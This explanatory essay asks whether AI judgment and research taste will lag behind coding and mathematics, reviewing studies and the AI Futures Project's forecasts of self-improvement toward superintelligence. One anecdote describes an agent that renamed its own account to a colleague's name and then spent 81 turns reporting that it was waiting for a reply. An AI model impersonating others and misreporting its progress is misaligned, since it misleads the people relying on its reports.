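On less regular problems, retries are far from independent. In Iyengar's example, an older model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, solved competition mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If the tries had been independent and the problems equally hard, it should have solved 96% of them at least once in ten attempts. The measured figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Checkers also share blind spots. On a similar test, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight AI judges.

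Even the perfect check in the example would help less if the model had blind spots. Suppose the model can never do 1% of steps and makes random slips on another 4%. Three tries at each step would then raise its chance of completing 20 steps only to about 82%. If it could never do 5% of the steps, retries wouldn't help, and the chance would stay at 36%.

Hilton has proposed a different account of long tasks, which also casts doubt on the calculation. A longer task has more steps, but it is also more likely to include a very hard one, and he suggests that the hardest step roughly determines whether a model succeeds. On his account, a model with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task has a one in eleven chance of completing a ten-hour task, compared with about one in a thousand if the error rate is constant. He thinks his account fits the data about as well as a constant error rate does.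 If he is right, models are more likely to complete long tasks without a check than the table suggests, but retries also help less, since a model may fail the hardest step every time.

Errors can also make further errors more likely. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a simple plan for keeping a running total and planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns. The more mistakes the record contained, the more new ones the models made. Models that reasoned at length before answering didn't show this effect, so it may matter less for recent systems.

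A model also has to act on evidence that it has made a mistake. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had an AI annotate 95 failed runs by older systems in which several AI agents worked together. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. A message sent to the wrong person is easier to overlook than a failing test. In one case they describe, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some files were. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

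### Why judgment gets so little feedback

Developers can't easily give a model as much practice at judgment as at programming. Suppose they wanted to grade eight attempts at each of 1,000 business decisions, and each decision took a year to play out. They would need 8,000 company-years of results, and they couldn't restart the market eight times to compare the attempts under the same conditions. A test suite that runs in a minute could grade 8,000 attempts at a programming task on one computer in less than six days.

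Hilton expects companies to pay for slow feedback eventually where the work is valuable enough, but much of people's work consists of tasks too small to justify the cost. Dwarkesh Patel, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), gives the example of identifying macrophages, a type of immune cell, on slides prepared in one laboratory's own way. It wouldn't be worth building a training process for that task and another for the laboratory's next one. People learn such tasks from a few explanations and some experience, and he argues that AI will need to do the same.

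Even when a program could check a task, developers can't train AI on the task until somebody writes that program. *Veritas* (2026) notes that most tasks from real-world use come without such a checker, and that writing one is slow and expensive. AI can do some of this writing. On one benchmark, checkers that the Veritas system generated scored 0.79 for agreement with the official verdicts, where 1 is perfect agreement, against 0.73 for the best rival. But AI can only help in this way when someone can say what a correct result would be.

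Research is also hard to train for because the experiments that call for the most taste use the most resources. Greenblatt says that training generally can't give a model as many resources per attempt as it would use in real work. But he adds that what a model learns from experiments that use fewer resources might carry over without much difficulty.

A model that gets little direct practice at judgment has to acquire it some other way. Greenblatt tentatively suggests that taste comes either from reinforcement learning in the relevant field or from *pretraining*, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. He doesn't think taste currently carries over well from one field to another, so outside the fields in which models have trained heavily, it would improve mostly through pretraining, which he guesses advances "maybe 2-3x slower" than AI overall.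 At that rate, a year of general AI progress would bring only four to six months' worth of progress in taste.

This estimate combines two guesses, since Greenblatt gives no measurements of how fast pretraining advances or how much taste comes from it. He also expected pretraining to advance unusually fast in 2026, and thought taste might improve rapidly as a result. Hilton says that progress in coding has come mainly from easily checked tasks, with some carry-over to the rest, but he calls this a qualitative impression.

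AI can also improve quickly at work that no program checks. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) draws on thousands of evaluations in which workers judged how well AI had done tasks from the labour market. Success rates rose quickly, and at a similar pace for short and long tasks. The length of task that AI could handle doubled about every 2.7 months. That is at least as fast as Greenblatt's figure of roughly 3.5 months for METR's tasks in 2025, although the two figures use different tasks and standards. Still, a worker can judge a report or a spreadsheet soon after reading it, which isn't possible with a five-year plan.

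## Will training on coding and mathematics also produce judgment?

Developers can give a model millions of programming problems to practise on, but very few five-year plans. People who make generalization forecasts think this matters less than it seems, because practice on programming problems may also improve the model's planning, or developers may find another way to grade plans. Anthropic's chief executive and researchers at OpenAI have made such claims, and several research groups have tested parts of them on small models.

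### What Amodei and OpenAI claimed

In Patel's February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, put a 90% chance on AI becoming a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. He attributed about half of the remaining 10% to events that would delay everything, such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroys the chip factories. The other half reflected his doubt about whether AI could do tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery as fundamental as the gene-editing method CRISPR, or writing a novel. He had no such doubt about coding, and expected AI to do all of it within one or two years.

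If no such disaster happens, these figures imply about a 95% chance that AI will master the hard-to-verify tasks within ten years. Amodei's forecast would still come true if AI mastered coding in two years and judgment in nine, a gap of seven years. It counts as a generalization forecast because of his reasons and his own expectation, which Patel's introduction gives as "just a few years".

Patel objected that the emphasis on verification suggested the models weren't generalizing, since people become good at both verifiable and unverifiable tasks. Amodei answered that he was almost sure because of generalization: "We already see substantial generalization from things that verify to things that don't." He gave no example in that exchange. The failure he described was a partial one, in which AI does everything verifiable and many, but not all, of those skills carry over to other tasks.

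Patel also doubted that verifiable skills alone could automate software engineering, because part of Amodei's work is writing long memos about his vision. Amodei replied that writing them is part of running a company, not software engineering. His forecast of one or two years for coding therefore leaves out some of the judgment about what to build.

Amodei bases his argument for generalization on the history of pretraining. OpenAI's first GPT model was trained on a narrow collection of text, mostly fan fiction as he remembered it, and generalized poorly to other kinds of writing. GPT-2 was trained on a broad sample of the web and began to do tasks it had not been specifically trained to do, such as continuing the pattern in a list of house sizes and prices, though not very well. Amodei thinks reinforcement learning is going through the same change, as developers move from mathematics contests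 to code and then to many other tasks. Patel asked why companies pay for training environments that teach a model to use one particular office program. Amodei said that Anthropic aimed to collect enough variety for the model to generalize, not to cover every skill.

The comparison with GPT-2 is weakest for judgment. The web contains writing about nearly everything, including strategy, but reinforcement learning requires a reward for each task, so developers can add variety only where they have rewards. Amodei's account allows for this by counting subjective rewards, such as human ratings, among those that developers can scale up. His forecast therefore depends partly on skills carrying over to other tasks and partly on finding ways to score work that no program can check.

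OpenAI's claim dates from July 2025, when its model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Three former medallists graded each proof and agreed on a score of 35 out of 42. In a statement copied on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, Alexander Wei, one of the researchers, wrote that they had done this through general-purpose reinforcement learning and extra computing power while answering, "not via narrow, task-specific methodology". In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, he and two colleagues discussed using these techniques on hard-to-verify tasks, without formal proof tools.

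If developers can reward a proof written in ordinary language, they might be able to reward a research plan similarly. But a training method that works for many tasks doesn't guarantee a system that is good at all of them. The same algorithm can train one system to play chess and another to play Go, and neither will play the other's game well. An Olympiad proof is also much easier to verify than a business strategy, since three experts can read it and agree on a mark.

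Ashvin Nair, who worked on reasoning models at OpenAI and now leads model development at the coding company Cursor, takes the opposite view from Amodei. In Latent Space's *[State of RL/Reasoning] IMO/IOI Gold, OpenAI o3/GPT-5, and Cursor Composer* (2025), he argued that reinforcement learning doesn't generalize beyond the kinds of task in the training set. Both men have seen training runs that outsiders can't inspect. They might agree about the near future, because a developer who accepted Nair's view could still keep adding kinds of task until the training set covered nearly all useful work, but they would disagree about work for which nobody can supply a reward.

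### Three separate assumptions

A generalization forecast can rest on any of three assumptions:

- Skills transfer by themselves, so a model needs no practice at judgment.
- Developers can replace the missing check. An AI judge, a written scoring guide (a *rubric*) or a record of what happened later provides the marks, and the model practises judgment directly.
- One general factor underlies all of a model's abilities, so whatever improves its mathematics improves its judgment too.

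These three assumptions lead to different expectations about the gap between technical skill and judgment. If skills transfer, developers get judgment without extra work. If developers have to replace the automatic checks used in coding and mathematics, they can't train judgment until they find a good way to grade it, and the resulting judgment may be no better than the grades. If a single factor drives all abilities, no lasting gap can open, however developers train their models. Evidence for one of these assumptions may not be evidence for or against the others.

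### Does practice at mathematics carry over?

Researchers can test transfer by training copies of one model on different material and then giving every copy the same exams. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Where and What to Reward?* with a four-billion-parameter model that had only been pretrained. They used the same algorithm to train each copy on about 5,000 prompts, which were either competition mathematics, questions from many subjects or ordinary chat requests.

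The researchers also varied the source of the reward. In some runs, a checker compared the model's final answer with a known one. In others, a *reward model*, a separate AI trained on human preferences, scored the whole reply.

Two of the tests measured chat by having an AI judge compare the model's replies with a reference model's. The score was the percentage of comparisons the model won. HumanEval consists of short programming problems.

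| Practice material | Source of the reward | HumanEval | AlpacaEval (chat) | Arena-Hard (chat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Known answers | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Many subjects | Known answers | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Many subjects | Reward model | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat | Reward model | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics raised the programming score by 24 points, although the mathematics prompts included almost no programming. It also improved chat, by about 45% as much as training on chat did on AlpacaEval and 71% as much on Arena-Hard.

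Even those shares may overstate how much skill carried over. A model that has only been pretrained often rambles or fails to answer the question, so almost any practice at giving complete answers could raise its chat scores. Yin and colleagues ruled out better formatting as the main reason for the gains on a mathematics test, but they didn't report the same analysis for chat.

The results also bear on Amodei's comparison with GPT-2. When the researchers replaced mathematics with questions from many subjects and kept marking against known answers, the AlpacaEval score rose only from 29.9 to 35.1. Another group's model, trained on 46 times as many of these questions with the same kind of checker, scored 30.3. When the reward model graded the answers instead, the same change of questions raised the score from 34.3 to 47.8. For a large gain, a model of this size needed both a wide range of checkable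 questions and a reward that depended on more than the final answer.

Skills carried over more easily from chat to mathematics and programming than the reverse. The copy trained only on chat, without reference answers, nearly matched the mathematics copy on programming and on a standard mathematics test. Training with the checker still helped on the hardest competition problems, where the mathematics copy scored 14.3% and the chat copy 11.7%. When Yin and colleagues then trained the chat copy on mathematics, its AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2 to 52.2.

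The same pattern appeared in a model with eight billion parameters and when a second AI judge scored the answers. The second judge was much stricter, giving the chat copy 21.9 on AlpacaEval instead of 61.2, so the ranking of the copies is more reliable than the size of the differences.

None of this measures research taste or strategic judgment. A good chat score means an AI judge rated a single reply highly, which reflects practical sense at most. Yin and colleagues also left out long tasks and didn't let the models reason at length before answering.

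### Citations as marks

Developers who don't want to rely on transfer can try to train judgment directly, but they need thousands of graded choices. Citation counts provide one kind of grade for published research. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) assembled about 720,000 pairs of papers, each pair from the same field and period. They used RLVR to train models to predict from titles, abstracts and dates which paper in a pair had more citations, and checked the predictions against the citation record.

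The researchers showed each test pair in both orders and counted an answer only if it was right both times, so random guessing would score 25%. Training raised the score of a model with 30 billion parameters from 69.7% to 82.7%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, without this training, scored 81.6%. The smaller model still outperformed its untrained version on papers from 2025, after the training data ended. Its score for predicting which of two conference submissions reviewers had rated higher also rose, from 76.8% to 88.5%.

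Some of the largest gains are misleading. A model with 1.5 billion parameters went from 5.3%, far below what guessing would score, to 61.9%. It must often have given an unusable answer or picked the same position whatever order the options were in, and part of what it learned was to stop doing so.

Tong and colleagues also tested whether taste carries over from one field to another, which Greenblatt doubts. When they trained the 30-billion-parameter model only on computer science, it gained 3.4 points on mathematics papers and 6.5 on physics papers, compared with 9.8 and 16.8 when they trained it on all fields. Training on computer science alone produced more than a third of the full gain in each of the other two fields.

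Predicting citations is only part of research taste. In one example, the model correctly chose a paper on a training algorithm over one on generating data, on the grounds that algorithms stay useful longer in a fast-moving field, and a good researcher might reason the same way. The authors' fame doesn't explain the whole result, because the gains persisted when both papers in a pair came from the same academic. But a model can predict what colleagues will cite without knowing whether a paper's claims are true or whether its experiments were worth running, and experiments that nobody ran have no citations to predict.

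Tong and colleagues then trained models to propose research ideas, using a small citation predictor as the reward. A panel of three AI judges preferred the trained 30-billion-parameter model's ideas to those of the same model before this training 81.5% of the time. Nobody carried out any of the ideas. Because AI models both supplied the reward and graded the results, a shared bias toward fashionable abstracts could explain some of the improvement.

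Telling a model what good work looks like seems to achieve less. According to *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026), leading models scored near chance when researchers put the evaluation criteria in the prompt. The models rated too much work favourably and bunched their verdicts in the middle. The paper proposes training models on the record of what each field published and how prestigious the journals were. A model trained that way learns to agree with past editors, including where they were wrong.

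### What a rubric leaves out

A rubric gives an AI judge several narrow questions to answer instead of one vague one. Choubey, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Design Taste through Verifiable Synthetic Environments and Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, used a rubric and automatic measurements to train a four-billion-parameter model to design web pages. They first tested each score and included it in the reward only if it agreed with expert designers at least 85% of the time, responded to deliberate damage, stayed stable when measured repeatedly and seldom favoured pages built to exploit it.

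Only 7 of 16 automatic measurements and 6 of 10 rubric categories qualified. Most of those that qualified, such as text contrast and consistent spacing, followed explicit rules. Only one of the four measurements of composition qualified. Writing quality and level of craft did not qualify, and the researchers had too few expert comparisons to test whether a judge could recognise a strong artistic direction.

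Expert designers then compared pages made for unfamiliar tasks, without knowing which model had made them. They preferred the trained model's pages to the untrained model's in 60% of 400 comparisons (95% interval: 55% to 65%), which just met the 60% target the researchers had set in advance. This is better evidence of taste than agreement with citations, because the designers judged finished work and their verdicts weren't part of the training reward.

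The pages also became slightly more alike. The trained model scored 0.454 on a measure of design distinctiveness, compared with 0.47 for the untrained one. In tasks that required a bold artistic style, 80% of the reward came from AI judges that favoured conventional designs. A strategist trained on a panel's average opinion might become conventional in the same way.

Much of the improvement also depended on checks during the work. The trained model could build a page, read a report on how it rendered and revise it. Without those tools, it kept only 35% of its gain on Choubey and colleagues' combined design score. The researchers also obtained about half of the trained model's gain on unfamiliar tasks just by rewriting the untrained model's instructions. The untrained model apparently already had some taste that its original instructions hadn't brought out.

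### Learning from how decisions turned out

A model can also learn from past decisions if somebody recorded the results. AI systems often attempt the same task several times, and two attempts may begin alike and then fork in different directions. If one succeeds and the other fails, their records show which direction was better. *The Tasteful Agent* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collects such forks from software and machine-learning tasks, along with cases in which an AI abandoned a failed approach and found one that worked. It turns each case into a question that describes the work up to the fork and offers two options.

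The researchers began with 4,657 possible questions and kept 502. They discarded questions that a panel of AI judges could answer from the wording alone, and questions on which the judges still disagreed after reading the full record. Human reviewers who saw the outcomes and stated a preference agreed with the answers to the remaining questions 98.8% of the time.

This test is much closer to research taste than citation prediction is, because the right answer depends on what happened when an AI tried each option. But the filtering removed decisions that remain debatable afterwards, and strategic judgment is largely about such decisions. Every task also ended in a test result or a score.

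Pan and colleagues used the 390 software questions to train a model with 27 billion parameters. One copy, the teacher, was told which option was better and wrote reasons for choosing it. Another, the student, learned to produce the same reasoning without seeing the answer. On tasks it hadn't trained on, the student's accuracy rose from 30.0% to 47.9%, again counting only answers that were right in both orders.

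Much of what the student learned was specific to the practice tasks. Accuracy on those tasks rose from 48.6% to 92.9% when each question was presented in a single order, where guessing scores 50%. On unseen tasks it rose less than half as much, from 42.7% to 62.4%.

The researchers also tested whether the student's choices were useful by giving its advice to another AI working on 41 unseen software tasks. That AI's success rate rose from 14.6% (six tasks) to 33.7% (about fourteen). With the correct advice at every fork, it reached 39.0%.

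This result probably overstates the value of the student's judgment. The forks came from earlier attempts at the same 41 tasks, so the advice also told the AI where the important decisions lay and what the options were. In ordinary work, the AI would have to find those decisions itself. The student delivered 78% of the possible benefit while choosing correctly only around 62% of the time, so pointing out the forks may have helped even when the advice was wrong. With so few tasks, the difference could also be luck. A comparison with randomly chosen advice would help to separate these explanations.

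### Does one factor underlie every ability?

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI compared the rankings of models on 17 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The median was 0.68 for benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, and 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) examined models from 2019 to 2025 and found that all 28 correlations among eight benchmarks were positive.

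Principal component analysis measures how strong this common pattern is by finding the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, one such sum captured about half of the variation. This result doesn't establish that the sum is general intelligence or that judgment will rise with it.

But unrelated skills can be highly correlated across models if developers improve all of them over time. Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. Suppose that developers improve two unrelated skills by 10 points a year, and that individual models differ from each trend independently and at random, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The correlation between the two skills will be 0.75 among models released evenly over six years, but only about 0.08 among models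 from a single year.

Comparisons between benchmarks often include models released years apart. Epoch AI's data on METR's time horizons run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Some pairs of benchmarks may have as few as five models in common. In a later note, Epoch AI said that these long periods help explain why correlations are high on some benchmarks even though current models differ on them.

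The scores also can't be used to tell why abilities rise together. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" one, a single ability determines how well a model does at everything. In the "contingent" one, the abilities are unrelated but rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but in the contingent one, judgment would improve only if developers invested in it specifically.

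One pattern in the data slightly favours the contingent world, though it was only borderline significant. The second-largest component, after the general one, separated out models that were good at operating computers but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that fitted it best were all versions of Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding, and Epoch AI suggested that without extra investment its models hadn't become exceptional at mathematics.

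Researchers disagree about how many factors explain models' benchmark scores. The *ADELE technical blog* cites studies that found one, two and three, and attributes the disagreement to changes in the models and to benchmarks that cover too few kinds of task. The benchmarks with the most weight in Epoch AI's general component consist largely of science questions, mathematics problems and code, all of which are quick to mark, so a factor they share may have little to do with judgment.

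Pan and colleagues' forks allow a more relevant comparison. Across 11 models, accuracy on the forks correlated at 0.63 with scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of fixes to real software. Models that were better at finishing software tasks also tended to choose better, but SWE-bench scores accounted for only about 40% of the variation in fork accuracy. The four best models on SWE-bench scored within 4 points of one another on that benchmark, but their scores on the forks spanned 10.7 points. For the software forks alone, where the link should be closest, the correlation was only 0.37. Eleven models are too few to settle the matter, since the approximate 95% interval around 0.63 runs from about 0.05 to 0.9.

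### Which assumption holds, and for what size of model?

The experiments best support the assumption that developers can at least partly replace a missing check. Training with citations, rubrics and recorded outcomes improved models of 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters on material outside their training sets. The evidence is strongest for web design and software advice, because the benefit appeared in experts' preferences and completed tasks. Success at predicting citations shows only agreement with a proxy, and the research ideas remain untested.

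The evidence for transfer is weaker and comes mainly from models with four and eight billion parameters. Transfer was strong from mathematics to programming but limited from mathematics to chat. None of these experiments tested whether practising proofs or code makes a model better at choosing research projects, which is the most important question for the generalization forecast. The evidence for a general factor consists of correlations, which would look similar if developers had improved each ability separately.

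All the trained models are almost certainly far smaller than the leading ones. If Amodei is right that generalization appears once training is broad enough, a small model trained on 5,000 practice prompts may not show it. The limited transfer in Yin and colleagues' experiment is therefore only weak evidence against his claim.

The successes may not extend to larger models either, because training mostly brought small models up to a level that leading models had already reached or passed. Tong and colleagues' best citation predictor finished about one point ahead of GPT-5.4. Pan and colleagues' student model scored 47.9% on the software forks, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 56.9% without that training. Leading models have already acquired some of this skill through pretraining, reinforcement learning or both. Nobody in these studies trained a leading model to see whether its taste would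 improve further.

If training judgment depends on substitutes for a direct check of correctness, judgment should catch up with coding and mathematics at different times in different fields. Software projects leave thousands of records for comparing one choice with another, and published research provides hundreds of thousands of pairs of papers to compare. Business strategy offers far fewer comparisons.

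## Could automated coders close the gap by speeding up AI research?

Automated coders could shorten the gap by speeding up AI research, even if none of their coding skill carries over to judgment. AI research takes a lot of code, so companies with AI to write it could run more experiments. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) concluded from public evidence that the components needed to automate the engineering side of AI development already existed. He was less certain about original research ideas, but thought models might start to produce them if current trends continue. The length of the gap then depends on how much automated engineering speeds up the rest of AI development.

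### What faster research does to the gap

Suppose checkable skill is T years away at today's pace, and judgment has just as far to go but improves k times more slowly. Judgment is then kT years away, which makes the gap (k − 1)T years. If T is 3, the gap is three years when k is 2 and six years when k is 3. Greenblatt's guess that pretraining advances two to three times more slowly than AI overall would put k between 2 and 3 if judgment improved only through pretraining.

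Now suppose that automated coders speed up all later progress. The gap shrinks in proportion:

| Pace of progress once coding is automated | Gap if k = 2 | Gap if k = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3 years | 6 years |
| 1.5 times as fast | 2 years | 4 years |
| 3 times as fast | 1 year | 2 years |
| 10 times as fast | About 4 months | About 7 months |

The tripling comes from Greenblatt's comment on *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*. He offered it as a minimum and didn't derive it from data. He also noted that fully automated research engineering would require high performance on some work outside formal domains.

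In this calculation, only the pace after coders arrive affects the gap. If AI assistance made progress 1.5 times as fast before then, coding would take two years instead of three, but judgment would still need the same amount of further progress, so both dates would move earlier and the gap would stay the same. Even if superhuman coding arrives early, that doesn't by itself imply a short wait for judgment.

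The calculation also assumes that faster research helps judgment as much as it helps other skills. Hilton expects AI companies to need slow feedback from real work, and faster coding can't shorten a one-year business trial to four months. To speed up progress in judgment, faster research would have to produce training methods that need fewer such trials.

### How AI 2027 gets from coding to taste

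In the *AI 2027* scenario, a superhuman coder arrives in 2027 and superintelligence follows within about a year. Lifland and Jurkovic expected the coder to have the median researcher's taste, though their definition doesn't require it. They also expected it to have learned to work without much checking, and they estimated how long that learning would take.

Lifland and Jurkovic started from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks with objective scores, and listed what an AI that had mastered it would still lack. At one milestone, the AI can complete month-long software projects when it has clear instructions and tests. At a later one, it can do the same with no tests and only a vague description of what the project should deliver. Lifland estimated that getting from the first milestone to the second would take six months at the 2024 pace of progress, with an 80% interval from under one month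 to 45 months. Jurkovic estimated three months, and two professional forecasters from FutureSearch estimated about 18.

The two authors based their estimates on how much RE-Bench scores fell when an AI could no longer make many attempts and keep the best one. That drop reflects the loss of a score to choose by, but not the difficulty of working out what a vague description means, which is a large part of what the AI would have to learn. If six months is too low, the superhuman coder arrives later, but the gap after it doesn't necessarily get longer, because the AI will have learned some judgment on the way.

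For the later milestones, the forecast estimated how long people without AI help would take to get from each one to the next. It then shortened that time according to how much the AIs of the period would speed up research. In the forecast, each doubling of this speed-up took about 70% as long as the one before.

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project reported that its old model had overestimated how much AI would speed up research before the superhuman coder arrived. With median settings, its new *AI Futures Model* (2025) put that milestone in December 2031, five years later than one version of the old model. Lifland and his colleagues attributed about two of those years to the smaller speedup. The old model had ignored diminishing returns, so a research effort twice as productive would have doubled the pace of progress forever. A calculation error had also exaggerated how much the intermediate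 AIs would help. Another year came from counting the computing power that experiments need, which the old model had left out.

### How taste enters the AI Futures Model

The new model has three stages. In the first, AI companies automate coding. In the second, AI's research taste improves until it matches that of its company's best human researcher, at which point people are no longer needed for AI research. In the third, AI improves itself until it reaches superintelligence, which here means being twice as far above the best humans as they are above the median professional at virtually all cognitive tasks.

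The gap for research taste is the length of the second stage. It depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good the AI's taste is when coding is automated, and how fast that taste improves. When Kokotajlo checked his own settings, he found that AI matched the median company researcher's taste at about the time it made coding ten times faster, in May 2030. That is close to what *AI 2027* assumed.

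In the model, better coding lets a company carry out experiments faster until it runs short of computing power, while better taste makes each experiment more valuable. Lifland's median setting made the best researcher's experiments 3.7 times as valuable as the median researcher's, so a company that replaced median taste with the best would learn 3.7 times as much from the same number of experiments.

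Improving taste could also become self-reinforcing. AI with better taste finds better training methods, which produce AI with better taste still. But each improvement also makes the next one harder to find. Two numbers determine which effect is stronger:

- *m* is the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of *effective compute*, which counts both the computing power used in training and improvements in how efficiently it is used.
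- *β* measures how quickly research gets harder. Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the effort needed for the next doubling by 2^β.

If taste is the only thing improving, it grows in proportion to S^m and difficulty grows in proportion to S^β, where S is software efficiency. The growth rate of S is then proportional to S^(m − β). When m is greater than β, progress accelerates until it approaches physical limits. The AI Futures Project calls this a taste-only singularity.

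In the median case, m is about 0.248 and β about 0.315, so each doubling of efficiency improves taste by about 19%, but the next doubling requires about 24% more effort. Better taste alone can't offset that added effort. Taste doubles after about four doublings of efficiency, and each doubling of taste takes 2^(β/m − 1), or about 1.2, times as long as the previous one.

If the first doubling took a year, five doublings would take less than three years at *AI 2027*'s ratio of 0.7 and almost seven and a half at the new ratio of 1.2. Progress is faster than this in the full model because computing power keeps growing and coding keeps improving.

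With Lifland's settings, 38% of the simulations meet the condition for a taste-only singularity, and in 17% the doublings speed up at least as much as in *AI 2027*. (The same post separately gives a 38% chance that the whole period from superhuman coder to superintelligence will be as short as *AI 2027*'s median.) The results vary widely because so little is known about m. The AI Futures Project based its estimate of how fast taste improves on how quickly AI had moved through the human range on various other measures. If measurable skills improve faster than unmeasurable ones, as gap forecasters believe, this method would overestimate m.

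### From automated coder to superintelligence

Progress can be fast without a taste-only singularity. With Lifland's settings, the model gives a 26% chance that superintelligence will follow the automated coder within a year and a 43% chance within three years. The model's median is about five years. Lifland raised these probabilities to 30% and 60% to account for things the model leaves out. His own median was about two years, and Kokotajlo's was about a year and a half.

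Lifland expected a faster pace than his model projected, for two main reasons. AI could also automate chip design, chip manufacturing and much of the wider economy. And once a company had abundant AI labour, it could turn to research that needed less computing power. Neither reason requires AI to have unusually good taste at the start.

These intervals end at superintelligence, so the wait for AI to match the best researchers' taste is shorter. Someone who accepts Lifland's median of two years should see a gap of several years between coding and research taste as one of the slower possibilities.

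In the model, the gap tends to be shorter when superhuman coding arrives earlier. Among simulations that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% have doublings that speed up more than in *AI 2027*, about twice the share among all simulations. One reason is that the modellers assumed a link between how quickly coding and taste improve. Kokotajlo wasn't sure that the pattern was right. He suggested that if coding takes longer to automate, companies will have far more computing power by then, and the remaining progress could happen extremely fast.

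### What the 2026 updates changed

In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo moved their dates for the automated coder forward by about the same amount. A commenter on the LessWrong copy gave dates similar to Lifland's but expected the coder somewhat sooner and AI as good as top experts at virtually everything somewhat later, which implies a longer gap than Lifland's.

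The project's next update, in the summer of 2026, changed how it treated research taste. The team had seen preliminary results from P-Zero Research, which was testing models' research taste. Claude Opus 5 appeared to match "expert humans" on tasks with verifiable results. Lifland raised his setting for how quickly taste improves with effective compute from 2.1 to 2.3, and his ratio between the best and median researchers' taste from 3.7 to 4. Brendan Halstead, a co-author, used 2.69 and 4.35 for the same settings. Kokotajlo kept his at 3 and about 4.

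If everything else stayed as it was in December, and m rose in proportion to the first setting and to the logarithm of the second, Lifland's changes would raise m from 0.248 to roughly 0.29, still below the threshold of 0.315. Kokotajlo's would raise it to roughly 0.38. On these rough figures, progress driven by taste alone would slow down under Lifland's settings but keep accelerating under Kokotajlo's, even though they disagree only moderately about how fast taste improves.

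The P-Zero results had not been published when these changes were made, and they concern experiments that could be scored. An AI might match experts at those experiments and still be worse than them at choosing a research programme that takes years to produce results.

The summer update also lowered the forecast probability of very fast progress. The AI Futures Project had assumed that AI benefits from a better training method as soon as it is discovered. But a company first has to train a new AI system with the method, and the revised model includes that time, which delays the next generation however quickly AI finds improvements.

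The project now relied most on how much AI speeds up human programmers to forecast when the automated coder would arrive. Kokotajlo estimated that AI multiplied their speed by 2, that the excess over 1 was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a multiplier of 20. The excess would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. One reader objected that such a trend can't be used to tell when programmers become unnecessary, because a multiplier applied to the output of zero programmers gives zero. Extrapolating the trend assumes that AI which helps people enough can also work without them.

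Halstead thought it plausible that the bottleneck for the automated coder itself would be "epistemics and alignment", roughly whether an AI reasons well about what is true and does what its developers want. If those improve more slowly than technical skill, companies might keep their programmers until AI has better judgment. The delay would then come before the automated coder, leaving little gap after it.

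All the project's forecasts now assume that AI development goes as fast as technically feasible, so a pause by companies or governments would delay the predicted milestones without showing that the model was wrong.

### Experiments need more than code

The main objection to a fast feedback loop is that AI research is limited by computing power for experiments rather than by the number of programmers. For this reason, the loop speeds up research less than expected in L Rudolf L's scenario. Lifland and Jurkovic made a milder version of this point in *AI 2027*, suggesting that if AI made researchers 50% more productive, limits on computing power might reduce the gain to about 15% faster progress in algorithms.

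The benefit of faster coding, even to a single researcher, depends on whether extra code can make up for other work. In July 2026, METR (2026) estimated the effect of multiplying a researcher's coding output by eight, assuming that coding took half their time. It used a standard economic formula in which total output is the amount of code raised to the power 0.5, times the amount of other work raised to the power 0.5. If the amount of other work stays the same, total output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

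This formula lets plentiful code partly replace careful thought. A researcher might, for example, test three ideas instead of working out which is best. If code can't replace thought at all, the speedup is much smaller. A two-hour task that was half coding would now take 67.5 minutes, which is only 1.8 times faster. Even instant coding would at most double the researcher's output, so Greenblatt's tripling would require AI to take over some of the thinking too.

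A company also needs computing power, so its progress rises less than its researchers' output. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, from February 2026, makes this explicit. In the model, research output is proportional to

(L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ

where L is human labour, f is the share of research tasks that AI has automated, and C is computing power. As f rises, people concentrate on the tasks that remain. When AI does 90% of the tasks, each remaining task gets ten times as much human attention. The exponents α and ζ determine how much extra labour and computing power help.

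The middle of METR's ranges gives an α of about 0.21. If computing power stayed constant, tripling output would take about 190 times as much labour per remaining task, so AI would have to automate about 99.5% of the work. At the top of the range, where α is 0.35, AI would still have to automate about 96%. If choosing and interpreting experiments makes up more than a few percent of AI research, automated coders with poor taste couldn't triple its pace in this model. To do that, they would already need much of the judgment that the faster research was supposed to produce.

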